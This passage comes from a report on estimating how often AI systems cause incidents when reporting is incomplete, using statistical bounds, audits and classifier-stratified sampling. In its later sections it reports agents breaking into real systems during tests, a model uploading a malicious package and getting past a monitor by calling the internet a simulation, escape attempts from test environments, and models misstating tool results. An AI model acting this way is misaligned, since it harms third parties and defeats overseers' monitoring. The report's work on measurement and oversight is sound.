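The correction can change whether Waymo or human drivers look safer. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate in Austin, where Waymo had few crashes. With the 29.3% correction, it would be 26% lower. But the correction is a national average from 2010, and the share of crashes that go unreported may be different in Austin more than a decade later.

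Correcting the human rate may also be a mistake. The correction is appropriate if the 159 crashes are all those that *should* have led to a police report, but not if they resemble the crashes that actually did. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which compares the types of crashes that automated vehicles and people have, cites IIHS figures showing that police were involved in 68% of the crashes that the coders considered reportable, 42% of those they marked "maybe" and 16% of the rest. Applied to all 736 crashes, these percentages imply that police were involved in roughly 160 to 200, at least as many as the 159 that the coders counted. If most of those cases led to a police report, the automated-vehicle count is already comparable with the human one, and correcting the human rate would exaggerate Waymo's advantage. If police often attended without filing a report, some correction is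 still needed.

The definition of a reportable automated-vehicle crash can also change the result. Of the 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that Jang studied, between 12% and 36% would have been reportable, depending on the definition. The strictest definition required at least a minor injury or an inflated airbag, and the loosest included every crash that a language model marked as at least possibly reportable. Of the crashes that IIHS had studied, the model marked 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, while the IIHS coders marked 21.6%. If the number of Waymo crashes rose in the same proportion, Waymo's crash rate would be 61% below the human rate instead of 68%.

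These judgements depend on descriptions written by operators, who often omit important facts. For 512 crashes, the operator named a police agency in a separate field of the form. Jang's model classified 240 of these crashes as not reportable, and 237 of those 240 descriptions did not mention the police. An analyst who relies on the descriptions alone could therefore undercount automated-vehicle crashes.

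An earlier comparison covering 7.1 million Waymo miles corrected for under-reporting, among other things, and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Injury comparisons should be less sensitive to the correction, since the telephone survey found that people don't report about 15% of injury crashes and 36% of damage-only ones. Correcting for this raises the human injury crash rate by 18% (dividing by 0.846) and the damage-only rate by 55% (dividing by 0.644).

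Researchers can avoid police files by using a source that covers both human drivers and autonomous vehicles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. If people are equally likely to file a claim after a crash with either kind of vehicle, dividing one claim rate by the other cancels out the reporting probability. People may be more likely to claim against a large company, in which case the true reductions would be greater.

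Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, using data from a state regulator and from Cruise, a Waymo competitor. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate, but Cruise's was significantly higher. A result for one operator may therefore not apply to another, even if researchers carefully correct for under-reporting.

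### Why the hospital studies come closest

The hospital studies come closest to identifying reporting probabilities without a model of why people don't report. HHS OIG drew its sample from a complete list of discharged Medicare patients, had physicians determine what had happened, and traced each event to the hospital involved. The telephone survey relied on the same person to remember both the crash and whether it was reported to police, so an error about either could bias the result. NASA's survey could not link events to reports.

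AI has no equivalent of the Medicare discharge list, which HHS OIG used to determine how many patients there were and which hospitals had treated them. It also has no equivalent of the medical record, which hospitals keep for every patient, whether or not anything goes wrong, because they need it for treatment and billing. Physicians can interpret records from hospitals they have never visited. Logs of AI systems vary between operators, may omit important actions and often do not show what happened to the person affected.

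HHS OIG could also examine patients' records and then question the hospitals about their incident reports. No public body routinely has both kinds of access to a random sample of AI deployments. Auditors with that access would still need clearer definitions than the hospitals had, since staff and reviewers often disagreed about whether an event counted as harm.

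## Ranges when the assumptions fail

If some operators refuse an audit, or an analyst doubts an exclusion, the data may still limit the incident rate to a range. Economists call a quantity *partially identified* when the data and the stated assumptions rule out some values but leave more than one. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) describes what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which says that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. He advises starting with weak assumptions and then seeing how much stronger ones narrow the range. Readers can then use the narrowest range whose assumptions they believe.

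### Reports without an audit

In the running example, 120 reports from 10,000 deployments are compatible with 120 to 10,000 incidents. Manski shows that the width of such a range equals the share of units with missing values, here 98.8%. Null returns reduce that share. If operators also filed 2,880 accurate null returns, the maximum would fall to 7,120 incidents.

If we assume that operators report at least 10% of incidents, there can be at most 120/0.1 = 1,200 incidents, which removes almost nine tenths of the range. This assumption is hard to defend, because in HHS OIG's first hospital study, state databases had received only about 1% of harm events. With a minimum of 1%, the ceiling would be 12,000, which is more than the whole register. The ceiling also depends on publicity. If journalists lost interest and reports fell to 60, the ceiling would drop to 600 even if just as many incidents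 occurred.

A regulator could narrow the range by offering a randomly chosen group of operators a fee for filing. Suppose 5% of that group report an incident, 75% file a null return and 20% stay silent. The group's incident rate is then between 5% and 25%, depending on how many of the silent operators had incidents. Because the regulator chose the group at random, the same range applies to all operators on the register, apart from sampling error. The general technique, which Manski calls an intersection bound, relies on the fact that a rate shared by several groups must lie inside every group's range. Its weakness here is that a fee might also attract false null returns.

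### Audits that some operators refuse

Suppose again that auditors select 494 deployments that sent no report, 94 operators refuse, and the auditors find 12 incidents at the other 400. Each selected deployment represents 20 on the register. If none of the 94 had an incident, the total is 120 + 20 × 12 = 360. If all 94 had one, the total is 120 + 20 × 106 = 2,240. Treating the refusals as random gave 416 earlier, but there is no evidence in the data for preferring that figure to any other in the range.

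Sampling error widens the range to roughly 230 to 2,590. An audit four times as large, with the same share of refusals, would cut the added width by more than half, but the range would still be 360 to 2,240.

Refusal rates are often much higher when participation is voluntary. In April 2020, Indiana tested a random sample of residents for the virus that causes COVID-19. The state contacted 15,495 people and ended with a sample of 3,658, according to *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data* (2020). With no assumption about the others, the range for the infection rate would be 76 percentage points wide. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Infections from Deaths, Confirmed Cases, Tests, and Random Surveys* (2021) used a model as well as survey data to get a much narrower range. It estimated that 272,000 people in Indiana had been infected by 1 May 2020, with a 95% interval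 of 228,000 to 323,000, when the state had confirmed only 18,630 cases.

### Weak shadow variables

The ordinary shadow variable method needs a flag with at least as many levels as the outcome. Chen and colleagues drop this completeness condition and call a flag that meets only the exclusion condition a *weak shadow variable*. Such a flag generally gives a range instead of a single answer.

The ends of the range are the fewest and the most incidents that any allowed set of weights for the returns can give. Each weight must be at least 1, because a return represents at least itself. The weighted returns must also add up to the numbers of flagged and unflagged systems on the register. A computer finds both ends by *linear programming*.

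In the earlier example with mild and severe incidents, a yes/no flag left the number of severe incidents anywhere between 100 and 800. But the linear program confines the total number of incidents to between 900 and about 1,133, or 9.0% to 11.3% of the register. Without the flag, the total could be anything from 200 to 4,600.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 customer-service dialogues from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Human annotators had rated every dialogue from 1 to 5, so the researchers knew the true average. They used language models simulating customers to set how likely each customer was to leave a rating, then hid the ratings of those who left none. Adding language models' scores of the dialogues cut the width of the range for the average rating from 2.05 points to 0.23. Prompts that asked for a service auditor's view gave slightly narrower ranges than prompts that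 imitated the customer, and yes/no questions gave the narrowest, at 0.16.

The gain for AI incidents could be much smaller. Simulated customers decided which ratings went missing, and a company with lawyers may decide quite differently what to report. The 89% also refers to an average over common outcomes, since 69% of the dialogues had a rating of 4 and only two of the 3,300 had a 1. If 7% of customers had given a 1 instead of a 4, the average would have fallen by 0.21, less than the width of the range. For incidents, the same shift could mean a rate of 7% instead of zero. The method can bound the share of a single outcome directly, but the experiment's main result does not show how well this works for a rare outcome.

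Chen and colleagues also allow the exclusion to fail by a limited amount. For each outcome, the analyst chooses how far the odds of silence among flagged systems, and among unflagged ones, can differ from the average odds for that outcome. In the earlier example with a yes/no flag and a yes/no outcome, the exact exclusion gave an incident rate of 10%. If the odds can differ from the average by a factor of 1.5, the range is 6.7% to 13.2%. With a factor of 2, it is 3.7% to 16.2%, which includes the 4.6% that Model 1 gave for the same data. This is still much narrower than the range of 2% to 46% calculated from the returns without a flag.

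### One parameter for selective reporting

An analyst without a flag can still examine how the estimate changes with the strength of selective reporting. The odds ratio from Model 2, which compares the odds of silence with and without an incident, measures that strength. As before, multiplying the odds of an incident among filers by this ratio gives the odds among silent deployments.

Filers sent 120 incident reports and 2,880 null returns, so the odds of a reported incident are 1 to 24. If sector is ignored, the 7,000 silent deployments give the following results.

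| Assumed odds ratio | Incident rate | Share of incidents reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 46% |
| 1 (incidents do not affect filing) | 4.0% | 30% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 18% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 9% |
| 10 | 21.8% | 6% |

Knowing only whether incidents make operators more or less likely to file can narrow the range. If incidents make filing more likely, the rate is between 1.2% and 4%. If they make it less likely, the rate is between 4% and 71.2%, which is almost as wide as the range of 1.2% to 71.2% that applies when the direction is unknown.

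Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, applied the same idea to COVID-19, using the odds of being tested instead of the odds of silence. At most 16.9% of Italy's population had been infected by 24 April 2020, assuming only that infected people were at least as likely as others to get tested. The upper limit fell to 9.4% if their odds of getting tested were at least twice as high, and to 5.1% if they were at least five times as high. In *How many people are infected?*, Ziegler (2020) found that assumptions about direction, like the first one for Italy, narrowed the range only a little in data from voluntary mass testing in Austria. He needed stronger assumptions to narrow it substantially.

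We cannot tell from the returns which row of the table is right, but we can use the last column to check whether an assumption is believable. Stoye used a similar check to criticise an earlier analysis by Manski and Francesca Molinari, which assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative test results were correct. If 10% of tests came back positive, that assumption implied that the tests detected only 22% to 53% of infections, far fewer than medical studies had found. It also meant that the upper limit on the infection rate could not fall below 40%, whatever the data.

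An audit that records incidents can estimate the odds ratio directly. If auditors examined 500 of the 7,000 silent deployments and estimated from their findings that there were 480 unreported incidents, the odds ratio would be about 1.8, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.4.

Lee, Morikawa and Kim (2026), in *A Semiparametric Model Approach to Data Integration under Missing Not at Random*, estimate such a parameter without auditing outcomes. They combine a selective dataset that includes outcomes with a random sample that has only background variables. Their model has one *tilting parameter*, γ, which measures how strongly the outcome affects selection. For a yes/no outcome, e^γ is the odds ratio in the table, and γ = 0 means that the data are missing at random (MAR). To estimate γ, they assume that one or more background variables satisfy the exclusion and completeness conditions of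 the ordinary shadow variable method. The analyst therefore has to defend an exclusion instead of guessing how strongly incidents discourage filing.

In their simulations, the method is biased when that exclusion is false. In one, both the outcome and the supposedly excluded variable affected selection, and the method's average error was −0.463, hardly better than the −0.491 from using the selective data alone. In another, selection was missing at random (MAR) but depended on that variable. A standard MAR method had almost no error, while theirs was off by −0.318. A valid but weak excluded variable makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation based on 50,000 Korean health-screening records, the typical error from sampling nearly tripled when age was the only excluded variable.

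Weak variables can also make software report misleadingly narrow intervals. Bücker explains that when the data are uninformative, the interval for a yes/no outcome's effect on reporting usually has no limit, so the analyst can see the problem. For an outcome such as the cost of the damage, the software may stop searching because the weights have become too large to compute, and then report a finite interval that looks like any other.

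### What the data can contradict

Some false assumptions produce impossible results. In the yes/no flag example, suppose the audit had found flags on 8% of systems instead of 17%. The two equations for the weights would then give each incident report a weight of about −1.4, and the estimated number of incidents in the register would be −286. With an audit of 500, sampling error would be unlikely to explain this, so at least one assumption would have to be false, though the calculation does not show which one.

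Chen and colleagues point out that sampling error alone can leave a linear program without a solution. Their estimator therefore permits small mismatches and penalises them, so it always gives an answer. An analyst who uses it should check the size of the mismatch, because a large one may mean that the exclusion is false.

A direct audit, in which auditors record incidents at a separate random sample of deployments, is a more general check. In the flag example, Model 2 gave an incident rate of 10%, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. An audit of 500 deployments might find a much lower rate, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. The two estimates would need to differ by around five points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so moderate violations of the exclusion would often go unnoticed.

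Without audited incidents, the exclusion itself remains untestable, so positive weights and a plausible estimate are only weak evidence that it holds.

### Are wide ranges useful?

In the 1950s, the statistician William Cochran used worst-case limits for surveys with missing answers. He later abandoned them as too conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Manski replies that if credible assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should accept that they cannot draw the conclusion they wanted.

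For reports alone, Cochran's objection seems right, since a rate between 1.2% and 100% helps with almost no decision. But a wide range can still be useful. Stoye's range for infections in Italy ran from 0.3% to 16.9% of the population, a factor of about 50. It still implied that at least 0.26% of infected people had died, enough to rule out the popular suggestion that the virus was no deadlier than flu.

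Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the range. The next table does this for the running example, without accounting for sampling error.

| Evidence | Assumption | Possible incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | none | 120 to 10,000 |
| Reports only | operators report at least 10% of incidents | 120 to 1,200 |
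| Audit with 94 refusals | none | 360 to 2,240 |
| Audit with 94 refusals | operators report at least 10% of incidents | 360 to 1,200 |
| Audit with 94 refusals | refusers had incidents one to five times as often as operators that cooperated | 416 to 642 |
| Audit that gains access to 47 of the 94 refusers and finds six more incidents | none | 480 to 1,420 |

The narrowest range depends on the figure of five times, which somebody would have to justify. Gaining access to half the refusers halves the width of the range without that assumption, so a regulator with money for more audits should probably spend it on access before drawing a larger sample. The same comparison works for other errors. The 94 refusals create much more uncertainty than the imperfect auditors in the earlier example, where not knowing whether the false alarm rate was 0% or 2% left the estimate between 404 and 788.

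Sometimes a regulator has to decide before anyone can do a better audit. For such cases, Manski recommends *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose an incident costs $10,000 on average, and compulsory monitoring would cost $5 million and prevent all of them. At the low end of the range, 360 incidents, monitoring would cost $1.4 million more than it saved. At the high end, 2,240 incidents, not monitoring would cost $17.4 million more than monitoring. Under minimax regret, the regulator should require monitoring as long as it costs less than $13 million.

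## Where random audits of AI systems are feasible

A random audit requires a list of units to sample from, a record of what each unit did, and permission to read those records. An AI developer has all three for the agent runs on its own computers. For AI systems at other organisations, the list is incomplete and the records are scattered. Nobody has a list of the people AI has harmed.

| | Agent runs inside one developer | Registered high-risk deployments | Harm to the general public |
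|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | the developer's run logs | a public register | phone numbers or addresses |
| Report stream | staff reports | operators' reports, perhaps null returns | news, complaints, lawsuits |
| Possible audit | reading random transcripts | inspecting random operators | interviewing random residents |
| Matching to reports | by run number | by operator and system | rarely possible |
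| Likely failure | missing transcripts | refusals and unregistered use | victims unaware that AI was involved |

### Agent runs inside one developer

Reviewers of agent runs can often record the incidents themselves, so the certainty-stratum design of Čiginas and colleagues fits this setting well. Confirmed staff reports form the certainty stratum, and reviewers sample from all other runs.

Developers mostly search their logs instead of sampling them at random. OpenAI ran an automated monitor over tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months, according to the trade news site IT Brief UK. The monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests. It flagged every case that employees had reported, and some that they had not. This suggests that it catches the kinds of cases employees notice, but the comparison can't show how many cases both missed.

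Searches also give poor estimates of incident rates. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's first count of break-ins during cybersecurity tests, which was six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later found a seventh run, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious, which lowers the rate to about one in 69 million. Most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work, so the second rate is a poor measure of how risky the cybersecurity tests were. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, but it does not give the total number of runs, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate.

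Even a developer's own sampling frame can omit relevant records, such as the transcripts Anthropic overlooked in its first scan. The same outside partner built the test environments in all four incidents. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A frame that left out tests built by partners would have excluded all four incidents.

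An audit also needs a careful definition of "incident." Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects an attempt to escape a test environment, blocks it and alerts a human. If the definition includes near-harm, auditors would probably have to count some of these blocked attempts.

This setting mainly lacks an outsider who draws the sample. Anthropic has given METR access, initially for eight weeks, to its employees and to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. This access might be enough for a random audit, but METR's task is to investigate incidents Anthropic already knows about.

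### Published rates from real use

OpenAI has shown that random sampling is practical on a large scale. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, sampled uniformly at random from four periods between August 2025 and March 2026. Automated graders checked the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, from about 700,000 conversations between 12 and 26 March 2026. The last column is calculated from those rates.

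| Behaviour | Cases per 100,000 replies | Random replies needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting information as true when the model's reasoning indicates otherwise | 322.3 | 930 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 206.8 | 1,450 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 32.1 | 9,300 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 | 58,000 |
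| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 81,000 |

These are rates of behaviour, and many of the replies probably harmed nobody. The rates for the rarest behaviours are also imprecise. The self-harm figure is based on about 26 replies, so with sampling error alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. If the grader wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 replies, seven of the 26 would be false positives.

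The sampling frame excludes business customers, software that calls the model directly, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may well choose temporary chats for the subjects they least want recorded, so the true rate of harmful replies about self-harm could be higher or lower than the published rate.

Random samples can contradict tests built from difficult prompts. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate for help with violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9% on prompts that had previously caused trouble, but fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues also found that rates often varied more within one model's period of use than between one model and the next, so auditors who sample only a single week could mistake such variation for a trend.

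The study's main purpose was to forecast these rates before release by having a new model answer old conversations. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later rate. The worst forecast was for a model that used its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the later rate was 35.2, so it is still necessary to sample real use after release.

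Williams and colleagues also randomly sampled about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI employees, drawing only from runs for which they had the complete code. They used the sample to test how well a language model could simulate the agents' tools, but they could also have audited it for incidents.

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, and about one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. The researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion because they could rarely see what the user did next.

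### The cost of rarity

If a share p of units had an incident, the chance that n random audits find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. At one incident per 10,000 units, auditors need about 30,000 random audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

By the same formula, finding no incidents in 500 audits is still compatible with a rate of about 3/500, or 0.6%. On a register of 10,000 deployments, that would be about 60 incidents.

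Measuring a rate takes far more audits than finding a single incident does. To estimate the rate to within about 20% either way, auditors need around 100 incidents, which means a million audits if there is one incident per 10,000. Whether audits are affordable depends on what is being audited. If a language model can review a transcript for 10 cents, 30,000 reviews cost $3,000. If inspecting a deployment costs $5,000, 30,000 inspections cost $150 million. The register in the running example has fewer than 30,000 deployments.

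Finding kinds of failure that nobody has defined yet is even harder. With 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold at 0.00286%, or about 20 cases in the sample on average. This is about seven times the rate at which a single case would probably turn up. They assumed that their automated audit would notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds.

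A failure can also be rare per attempt but happen many times across all users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports an experiment with 313 harmful requests. Only a small share drew a harmful answer when sent once, but the number kept growing as the researchers repeated the requests up to 10,000 times. More attempts sometimes changed which model looked safer. A request that draws a harmful answer once in 5,000 attempts would usually pass a single test but produce about 200 harmful answers in a million attempts.

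### Sampling what the classifier did not flag

When incidents are rare, auditors can reduce the sample size they need by sampling more heavily where they expect incidents. Suppose a developer has logs of 1 million agent runs, and a classifier flags 10,000 of them as suspicious. Reviewers read a random 500 of the flagged runs and a random 5,000 of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
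| Runs | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Runs reviewed | 500 | 5,000 |
| Runs that each review represents | 20 | 198 |
| Incidents found | 80 | 0 |
| Estimated incidents | 1,600 | 0 |

The estimate is 1,600 incidents, with a standard error of about 160 from the flagged runs. If the classifier caught every incident, a simple random sample of 5,500 runs would have contained about nine incidents and given a standard error of about 540. Matching the stratified design's standard error would have taken around 60,000 random reviews.

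Even if reviewers find no incidents in 5,000 unflagged runs, the incident rate among unflagged runs could still be as high as 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which would mean 594 incidents in 990,000 runs. Without those 5,000 reviews, the data would set no useful limit on the number of incidents the classifier missed.

A developer that trusts its classifier would review only the flagged runs and report 1,600 incidents. This assumes that the classifier flags every incident, much as a raw count of voluntary reports assumes that operators report every incident. In the stratified design, the flag affects only a run's chance of being reviewed, and the weights of 20 and 198 correct for the unequal chances. A poor classifier therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. If the flags were random and the 1,600 incidents were spread evenly over all the runs, the standard error would be about 560,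 only slightly larger than for a simple random sample.

Classifiers can miss the runs that matter most. Anthropic tested new monitors on the transcripts of its earlier incidents. The monitors would have missed the incident Anthropic found most concerning, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model's reasoning had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and the monitor accepted that description.

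Suppose the classifier in the example had missed 400 incidents. A sample of 5,000 unflagged runs would contain about two of them on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. Each one found would add 198 to the estimate, so reviewers should check it carefully, since mistaking a harmless run for an incident would add just as much. With 5,500 reviews in total, the estimate would be most precise if auditors reviewed about 850 flagged runs and 4,650 unflagged ones. This split makes the number of reviews in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of the outcome within it.

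If the classifier gives every run a score, auditors can use the scores as well as the flags. Čiginas and colleagues use regression predictions in a similar way. Let sᵢ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that run i had an incident, and πᵢ the chance that reviewers read it. The estimated total is

Σ sᵢ + Σ (Yᵢ − sᵢ)/πᵢ

where the first sum covers all runs and the second only the reviewed ones. The first sum is what an analyst who trusted the classifier would report. The second estimates how far off it is. Suppose the scores add up to 2,400 but the reviewed runs imply that they are 800 too high in total. The estimate is then 1,600. Good scores leave only small errors to estimate, which makes the result more precise.

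When a log is very large, even a large random sample of unflagged runs can leave many incidents undetected. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, the first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and left about 472 million unflagged. If reviewers read a random 30,000 of those and found no incidents, there could still be around 47,000 among the rest. To lower that upper limit to 100, they would have to read about 14 million transcripts, which would cost $1.4 million at 10 cents each.

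### Registered deployments of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, which could become a sampling frame for audits. Under Article 49, providers must register most such systems before selling them, and public authorities must register when they use one. Private companies that use a system do not have to register, so a single entry for a hiring tool could represent one employer or a thousand.

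An auditor could still sample the deployments in two stages. Suppose the auditor draws one system in ten from the database, obtains each provider's list of customers, and draws one customer in five. Every deployment then has a 1 in 50 chance of selection, so each sampled deployment counts as 50 in the estimate. This works only if providers hand over complete customer lists.

The inspectors would need more than the operator's own files. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), to explain an agent's failure, investigators need logs of its activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. A hospital might hold the activity logs while the developer holds the model's reasoning and another company runs the tools. Publicly available reports usually omit this material because it is sensitive.

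Records may also disappear before the audit. Article 26 of the AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. An auditor who arrives in January to check the previous year might find nothing from before July. Auditing twice a year or lengthening the retention period would largely avoid this.

If inspectors can establish whether each selected deployment had an incident, they can use the anchor stream or the certainty-stratum design. If they can check only the system's settings or a flag on its logs, the analyst needs null returns and one of Wang and colleagues' two models, and must rely on that model's assumption about why operators do not file. Neither approach is possible in the EU yet, because the main duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, the database is unlikely to be close to complete.

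### Harm to the general public

The natural way to audit harm to the public is to survey randomly chosen residents, with one person over a year as the unit. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that some harms are too private or diffuse for incident reports to capture, and that measuring them requires surveys and data from AI providers.

Surveys already measure exposure to AI. Mengesha and colleagues cite one from October 2025 in which 35% of US adults under 50 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. In another, from spring 2025, 52% of US teenagers regularly used AI companions, chatbots designed for personal conversation. A similar survey could ask about harm, but it would find few cases of rare harms. NHTSA's telephone survey of car crashes reached 32,734 people. If an AI harm affected one person in 10,000 each year, a survey of that size would find about three cases.

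Interviewers could save time by screening people first. If all the harm fell on the 35% who use AI for mental health support, interviewers would still have to contact 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, but they would need to fully interview only about 10,500 of them.

Survey respondents cannot report a harm that they don't attribute to AI. The victim of a telephone scam, for example, may not know that the caller's voice was artificial. People who died or became seriously ill cannot answer, so a survey would miss some of the worst cases unless interviewers also asked about relatives.

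Matching survey answers to public reports would rarely work, because news stories often omit names and surveys usually promise confidentiality. The survey alone could estimate the incident rate, subject to survey errors. To estimate the probability that an incident is reported, interviewers would have to ask victims whether anyone had reported the harm, and victims often would not know.

A provider could instead draw a random sample of conversations, as OpenAI did. This gives good data on a correlate of harm (M) but seldom shows whether the person was harmed (Y). Public databases can't be used to link M to Y because they contain only incidents, and both of Wang and colleagues' models need null returns (reports that no incident occurred). A provider might follow up with a survey of a random sample of consenting users, to record both M and Y for the same people.

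User feedback cannot replace a random sample. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Relying on complaints would therefore tend to miss those conversations. They also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of users giving feedback may have changed over that time.

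### Who could compel an audit

A developer can sample its own logs at any time, but an outside auditor needs an invitation or legal power to do so. As of December 2026, the existing legal powers are designed for purposes other than random audits.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, according to "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (The Next Web, August 2026). Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model when the provider's information is not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 92 does not provide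 for randomly sampling conversations or agent runs. The Commission might obtain a random sample by using its separate power to request information, but it would have to show that it needed the sample to assess compliance.

The AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models also require some providers to monitor their systems after release. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies how providers should analyse the data they collect. A provider could presumably comply by following up complaints, without taking a random sample.

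"The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals for regulating frontier AI that were before the US Congress on 4 December 2026. All three would set up evaluations of advanced models. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might be able to draw random samples of internal runs. However, the power to evaluate a model does not by itself require evaluators to sample its past runs. For evaluations to produce incident rates, the law or the regulator's rules would probably have to require that evaluators choose the runs themselves and that the company keep all its logs until they have done so.

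Legislators would also have to decide whether audit findings can be used in lawsuits. According to McGregor, companies avoid creating written records of harm for fear of being sued. An audit creates such records, even at companies that had never reported anything. Barring the use of findings in lawsuits might improve cooperation, but it could also deprive victims of evidence.

### Random units or the riskiest ones

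A regulator with a small budget may prefer to audit the systems that look most dangerous, because each incident it finds is a chance to warn a victim or fix a fault. In the example with 1 million agent runs, 16% of the reviewed flagged runs were incidents. Spending all 5,500 reviews on flagged runs would have uncovered about 880 incidents instead of 80. Random audits also intrude on many people who have done nothing wrong. Removing names and using automated graders, as Williams and colleagues did, only reduces this intrusion.

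Auditing only the riskiest units requires knowing which they are, and voluntary reports can mislead a regulator about this when some sectors report a smaller share of their incidents than others. Suppose the register of 10,000 deployments is split evenly between two sectors. Banks had 100 incidents and reported 80, while recruiters had 500 and reported 40. Banks look twice as risky from the reports, so a regulator audits 500 banks that reported nothing and finds about two incidents. It would have found about 46 at 500 recruiters that reported nothing. Even a regulator that cares only about catching incidents would benefit from a small random sample to help it decide where to look.

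The regulator can also divide its audits between deployments that look risky and the rest. Suppose it can afford 500 audits, and the register has 9,880 deployments without reports. Suppose also that 1,000 of these look risky, and that they account for 240 of the 480 unreported incidents.

| Audits | Incidents found on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random from all 9,880 | 24 | 93 |
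| 500 of the 1,000 that look risky | 120 | none, because 8,880 deployments had no chance of selection |
| 200 of the risky ones and 300 of the others, chosen at random within each group | 56 | 86 |

The divided plan finds more than twice as many incidents as the purely random one and estimates the total slightly better. It requires only that every deployment have some known chance of being selected. Even operators that look safe have a reason to behave well, because they could still be audited.

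The argument for targeting is strongest for catastrophes. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of 1 million would have less than a 10% chance of containing one. They suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and correcting for the uneven sampling afterwards, but this may not work for a failure that arises only when a model gains a new ability, because old conversations might never trigger it. Auditors have to try to provoke such failures in tests, even though the results will not give a rate.
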